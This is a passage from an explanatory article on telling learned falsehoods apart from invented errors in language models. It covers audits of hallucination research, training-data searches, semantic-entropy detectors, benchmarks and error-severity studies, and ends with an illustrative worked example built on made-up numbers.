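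Comparing the wrong answers with each other helps distinguish the two. Edison's name would come up every time, while the invented birthdays would probably differ, as DeepSeek's three dates for Kalai did. But models also repeat some of their inventions, such as Claude's imaginary expert "Elena Vasquez". If a model answers "Yale" ten times out of ten, it may have learned a false claim about this senator, or Yale may be its usual guess for senators.

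Many researchers don't test whether errors persist when the prompt changes. Of the 91 hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 41 did. About 15% of the papers passed the audit's first two filters, on how they define hallucination and treat uncertainty, and concluded that fixing the errors takes outside knowledge or retraining. Most of those (11% of all 91) hadn't first checked whether rewording the prompt would fix the errors. Only 23% treated detecting hallucination as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

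### Permission to say "I don't know"

Three of the four instructions that Kim and colleagues used asked only for a short answer. The fourth asked for the most likely answer but told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Adding that instruction changed the labels a great deal:

| Label | Share of wrong answers without the fourth instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
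| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the apparent confabulations were therefore answers that the model sometimes withheld when given the option. If the chatbot in the example says it doesn't know instead of answering Yale, its original answer was probably a guess, and a guess is more likely to be invented than repeated.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because one "I don't know" is enough to change the label. A model that said Yale in 29 versions and abstained in one would count as having expressed uncertainty. Being allowed to abstain might also make a model more cautious about everything. A researcher can check this by giving the same instruction with questions the model normally gets right.

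If the chatbot keeps saying Yale despite the instruction, it is more likely, but not certain, that it learned the falsehood rather than invented it. Developers' tests often reward guessing, so a model may state a guess as confidently as a fact that appeared many times in its training data.

### Searching the training text

Searching a model's training text is the closest researchers can come to finding the source of a false statement, but few developers publish that text. Ravichander and colleagues traced errors in several models but had the full training text for only one, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. For the others, they searched public collections of web text that the developers might have used.

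In one test, they took 500 wrong answers about where senators went to college and looked for documents that linked each senator with the right college or the wrong one. They commonly found documents with the right college. For the senator in the example, this would mean that the training data probably linked her with Ohio State, yet the model still answered Yale. Adding more text about her education might not help much, and neither would removing misinformation, since there was little to remove.

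The researchers got a different result when they asked models about meetings between historical figures whose lives hadn't overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the training text is unlikely to have suggested a meeting. The falsehood came from the question, and the models elaborated on it.

A match in the training text can also be misleading. OLMo named 73 software packages that don't exist in the public index, and 28 of those names were in its training text. The text often used these names accurately, for files inside one programmer's project, packages that had since been withdrawn, or parts of other packages. In those cases, OLMo repeated the name but added the false claim that anyone could download a package with that name. Removing false statements from the training data wouldn't prevent this kind of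 error.

Even if a false claim appears word for word in the training data, it may not have caused the model's answer. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A large collection of web text can include news articles that correctly give it as Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give it as Kenya, so finding the conspiracy sites doesn't explain why a model answered Kenya. Failing to find a claim doesn't prove that the model invented it either, because the text may imply it in other words. Proving the cause would require retraining the model without the suspect pages, much as Alber and colleagues trained matched models on medical text.

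Counting matches is also less reliable for popular myths. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that, when models had to answer from a given passage, answers whose wording was common in the training text were more likely to be true. That makes sense for ordinary facts, but the same signal would make "Edison invented the light bulb" seem true because the false claim is common.

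### Why detectors miss well-learned falsehoods

These tests take too long to run on every answer, so researchers have developed automatic detectors. Many look for signs that a model is uncertain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe one of the best known. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
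2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers in group *i*, and the *semantic entropy* is

*SE* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

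If the chatbot says Yale ten times, the entropy is 0. If it says Yale five times and Ohio State five times, the entropy is 0.69. If it names ten different colleges, the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The detector flags answers with high entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank the wrong one as more doubtful about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a method that didn't group answers by meaning. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When one model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" and "1 October 1998", the method treated them as conflicting answers.

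They call the errors that this method targets confabulations, but they mean claims that are wrong *and arbitrary*, which change for no good reason between one attempt and the next. The later paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way. For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is an error that persists. The two meanings overlap only in part:

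| A model's answers to one question | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Edison" every time | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Ten different wrong birthdays | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong at first, right in some later versions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation, if the changes are arbitrary |

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception. Their measure, semantic entropy, would give a firmly learned myth the same low score as a well-known fact.

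Ganesh and colleagues found this problem in other detectors. They tested 16 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They checked whether each model kept its answer when they changed the prompt, and counted an answer as consistent if two random versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. They then checked whether four detectors' scores differed between right and wrong answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones.

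On the three benchmarks that the paper discusses most, with four detectors each, scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of the four comparisons on *TruthfulQA*, the test built from popular misconceptions, found a significant difference between right and wrong answers. The conclusion that detectors track consistency and not correctness is therefore well supported for misconceptions, but too strong for the other two benchmarks, where six of the eight comparisons did find that difference.

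The comparisons used average scores for each model, so a detector might still catch some individual errors that the averages hide. The four detectors were also fairly simple. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a detector that measures only how certain a model seems cannot check the facts, and a model can learn a repeated falsehood as firmly as a repeated truth.

An overall accuracy score doesn't show the difference either. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B both got about 35% right. Reordering the answer options changed Llama 2's choice on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%. In one case, Llama 3 kept recommending tetracycline to a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A closely related model changed its answer when the options were reordered, so asking again would expose its error but not Llama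 3's.

Ganesh and colleagues found mostly persistent errors on *TruthfulQA* and far more random ones on Med-HALT. This fits the idea that people's misconceptions produce stable errors while missing knowledge produces guesses. However, some of the difference could arise because they varied the two tests differently. On *TruthfulQA* they only reordered the example questions that came before the real one, which may change a model's answers less than reordering the answer options does.

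### Fourteen methods tested again

Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The models answered trivia and short factual questions from memory. The seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations. A method can therefore perform well partly by flagging answers in which the model already says it is unsure.

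With the "I don't know" instruction, the seven methods missed 50% of confabulations, 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of expressed uncertainty. The few confabulations that remained despite the instruction are the closest match in this study to a firmly learned misconception. But the methods differed so much that the 50% is only a rough figure.

The results for correction are clearer. Without the "I don't know" instruction, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Part of that gap follows from the labels, since a question the model sometimes gets right will be easier to correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the reworded questions, and that methods that don't use rewording had the same trouble.

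Methods that supply outside knowledge did best on confabulations, but corrected only about 20% of them. More text doesn't help if it lacks the missing fact. Among the uncertainty methods, those based on a model's internal activity detected confabulations better than those based on its wording. Using internal activity could eventually help with learned falsehoods too, but this study can't show whether it does, because it doesn't separate learned falsehoods from missing facts.

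### What current benchmarks count

A model's score on a benchmark depends on which of these errors the benchmark counts. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, leaves out false answers that agree with the training data, so a model could repeat popular myths and still get a perfect score. The benchmark can also count a true answer as a hallucination. In one example, a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is true, but it contradicts the document.

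*HalluLens* adds three tests. Two require answers about subjects covered by Wikipedia, one short and the other long. The third uses questions that imply a nonexistent thing is real, so a model that describes it is elaborating on a false premise. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each run so that models can't learn the answers in advance. They consider *TruthfulQA* no longer useful, partly because it has entered training data and partly because some of its reference answers are wrong. That leaves researchers without a good standard test for repeated misconceptions.

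Newer models still invent a great deal on tests designed to make them do so. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places or works, a quarter about events after the models' training data ended, and a quarter about obscure facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The table gives six of the results.

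| Model | Abstained or hedged | Correct, without hedging | False, without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 8.5% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 9.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% |

These are not error rates for everyday use. Half of the questions had no correct answer, so abstaining was the best reply. The researchers also switched off web search and excluded responses where the model had reasoned first, though many people now rely on both search and reasoning. When two people labelled a sample of the responses, the differences between models were smaller than in the automatic scores.

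None of the four groups of questions tests popular misconceptions. The scores therefore mainly measure how often models fabricate, or elaborate on something that doesn't exist. Questions about recent events may also have led models to repeat some facts that were once true.

### Counting errors by how much harm they could do

Knowing whether an error is repeated or invented doesn't show how much it matters. Allaf and Ozcan put their 100 orthodontic questions to five models and sorted the 500 answers by severity. Of these answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment.

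Most of the difference came from citations. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and searches found no record of about half of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave three per answer, and searches found no record of 16%. Every Llama answer had at least one hallucination, compared with 73% of Claude's. The rate of errors that could affect treatment varied less, from 10% to 16% across all five models. In 78 answers, the only problem was that a database request had failed, so nobody could tell whether the citation was real. Leaving these out lowers the overall hallucination rate to 74.2%.

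Of the 65 serious errors, 60 came in answers to questions that contained something invented. The serious error rate was 26.7% for those questions and 1.8% for the others. So the serious errors in this test were mostly elaborations on a false premise. But the scoring rules exaggerate the difference, because a made-up treatment protocol could count as a serious error only if the question contained an invented element.

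Allaf and Ozcan used their own judgment to decide which errors were serious. They compared six definitions of a serious error, including their main one, and the overall error rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the serious error rate, depending on the definition. A dentist who relies heavily on references might consider false citations more serious than they did.

### Dividing up a 20% error rate

This example uses made-up numbers to show why the cause of an error matters to anyone trying to fix it. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A researcher runs the 200 errors through the tests in order and puts each one in the first group it fits.

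| Result of the tests | Errors | What is most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The error traces to a false page, prompt or training text | 60 | Remove or outweigh the false source, or train the model to challenge false premises |
| The answer changes when the question does | 90 | Abstain when the answers disagree, or look the fact up |
| Neither | 50 | Supply the missing fact, and keep looking for a cause |

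Taking the most common of several answers would often fail to correct the 90. In Kim and colleagues' study, the right answer to a typical semantic illusion came up only about once in six to eight attempts, so a wrong answer could easily be the most common. Abstaining is safer, but it leaves the user without an answer.

Some of the 50 unexplained errors may be habitual guesses or mistakes in reasoning. Others may come from false claims in training text that the researcher couldn't search, and those should be counted with the first 60.

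Now suppose the developer adds a perfect detector of inconsistency and has the model abstain whenever the detector flags an answer. The 90 unstable errors disappear, and 110 remain. The 60 errors that trace to a false source then make up 55% of all errors, up from 30%. A real detector that missed 36% of unstable errors, as the methods in Kim and colleagues' study did, would catch about 58 of the 90 and would probably flag some correct answers as well.

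A second model with the same 20% error rate could need different treatment. Suppose 150 of its errors trace to false sources, 30 change when the question is reworded, and 20 do neither.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Left after abstaining on every unstable error | 110 | 170 |
| Left after correcting every false source instead | 140 | 50 |

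Under the *HalluLens* definition, errors that match a false source aren't hallucinations, so the first model would have at most 140 and the second at most 50, although each model would give users 200 false answers. Neither count measures how harmful the errors are. If ten of the first model's unexplained errors were wrong drug doses and its other 190 were wrong release dates for films, the developer should fix the doses first.
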